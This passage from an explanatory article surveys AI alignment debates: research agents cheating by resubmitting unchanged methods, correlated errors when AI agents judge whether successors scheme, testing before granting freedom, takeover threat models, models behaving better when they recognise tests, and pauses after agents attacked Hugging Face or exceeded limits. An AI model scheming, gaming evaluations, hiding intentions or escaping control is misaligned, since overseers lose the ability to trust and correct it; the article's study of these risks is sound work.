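The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### When every check makes the same mistake

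Chen and colleagues chose known failures partly so that they could use benchmarks, rather than people's open-ended judgement, to determine what worked. Somebody still has to judge whether good benchmark results mean a model is safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a chain of honest AI researchers could get this judgement badly wrong.

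Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine a series of agents. Agent N helps people estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, developers release Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan could fail if an agent sabotages the research or if nobody finds a way to align its successor. The researchers set both possibilities aside and ask what happens if everyone is trying to get the right answer.

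They worry most about errors that the checks share. They give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose that before reading them we think scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, which reduces its probability to about 0.1%. If they all amount to the same piece of evidence, the odds only double and the probability is still 33%. Treating the papers as independent could therefore make us far too confident, even if each paper is sound.

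Human scientists share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after contrary experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AIs doing research to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also share the same weights, so they may all miss the same errors. A false belief that a model is safe could also do more harm than a false theory of light, because it could lead to the model's release before anyone finds the mistake.

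They suggest testing possible remedies on problems whose answers are already known. For example, one team could ask an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, also with AI help, could try to find them. The test would estimate c in the formula above, at least for the kinds of error someone has thought to hide.

### A behavioural science of AI

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the case for small steps. He thinks it is misleading to imagine people shaping one "seed" AI so perfectly that it stays safe while turning itself into a superintelligence. If each generation of AI is good enough, it can concentrate on making the next one safe, without having to manage the whole transition to superintelligence.

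For each generation of models, developers must still solve the problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". They can test a model only where its misbehaviour would be survivable, but they need it to behave well where it would have a real chance of escaping human control. They can't test it in the second situation and start again if it misbehaves.

He places much of his hope in a behavioural science of AI. Psychologists learn about people from slow, expensive experiments with strict ethical limits. AI researchers can test the same model in a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, retrain it and quickly repeat the whole process. They might use the data to develop theories that predict how a particular kind of training will affect behaviour in new situations.

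Developers could practise such predictions on harmless examples. Suppose they have trained a model not to press a button that would give it more computing power, and they want to know whether it will still refrain when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training, then see whether the model presses the button when it talks to them. If it never does, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

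This works because one group of football fans is much like another. But a chance to seize power may be unlike anything developers can safely use for practice. Carlsmith therefore wants them to make a model more capable while its options are still restricted, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom, so that its capabilities and options don't change at the same time. Similarly, it is easier to predict how a kind friend will respond to a chance to steal from you than how she will respond after a drug has transformed her intelligence.

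### How exactly must the aims be right?

How much error each step can tolerate depends on what people want from the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a complicated mix of alien drives that lead to good behaviour in training but to catastrophe once the system is powerful enough. In an essay on their book, Carlsmith agrees that if a superintelligence reshapes the world to suit its own long-term goals, even a slight flaw in those goals could be disastrous. But he thinks developers should pursue the less demanding aim of building an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

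He compares this to recognising pictures of cats. A program may classify nearly every picture correctly although its concept of a cat differs from ours. The difference could matter much more if someone asked it to produce the most cat-like image possible. Like the cat classifier, an AI might have a slightly odd concept of honesty but still refuse to lie in every situation it meets.

This makes small errors less alarming, as long as the AI isn't searching for ways around its own rules. An AI working hard towards a long-term goal might search for them, and find a harmful plan that its concept of honesty happens to permit. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still says that relying on the alien drives of smarter-than-human AI "seems extremely dangerous".

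### The first real chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think that one step will differ from the others, because after it an AI could kill everyone and prevent people from changing its goals. Every test before that step lacks this real opportunity, just as Bob's trial as a pretend dictator gave him no real power.

Other critics of the book reply that there won't be one decisive day. Companies already use AI systems in the real world and give each generation more freedom. If models were developing a tendency to act covertly, they would cause small harms first, then larger ones, so people would have many warnings before a failure could threaten everyone. These critics don't claim that developers will necessarily respond well to the warnings.

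The warnings might also stop too early. Suppose AI systems learn to hide their intentions reliably at a capability of 10, on some scale, but can't seize power until they reach 20. Researchers could then catch and study only schemers below 10, which may differ from later ones because they are bad at hiding. Between 10 and 20, every step would look safe. The critics find this implausible, because it requires a model to wait for a later generation to act. But a model that merely behaved better whenever it recognised a test would also make the evidence unreliable, and OpenAI and Apollo Research have already found signs of that.

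Carlsmith discusses tricking a model into believing it has a real chance to escape. A very capable model might see through the trick, though researchers may one day be able to change its beliefs directly by altering its internal signals. He doesn't think they can count on this, and suspects they will always have to take some step without knowing how it will turn out.

### Safety cases and pauses

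Developers already have to act when they can't predict what a model will do. One response is to write a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs, not only before release. There is no finished model to test at that stage, so the argument must rest on predictions from earlier models, or on safeguards that would contain the new one even if those predictions were wrong. A safety case can make its assumptions easier to see. Bowkis and colleagues mention a proposal to map how its pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a safety case can't reveal a dependence that nobody has thought of.

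Another response is to pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

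These pauses give some support to the case for small steps, because the failures came to light while companies could still survive them and respond. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given, so in that case a check worked before the public had access to the model.

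In its assessment of the security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic says that auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests should help to catch a repeat, but Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

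A pause gives people time to repair known faults and perhaps to look for others, but the company that pauses loses time to its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it was without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.
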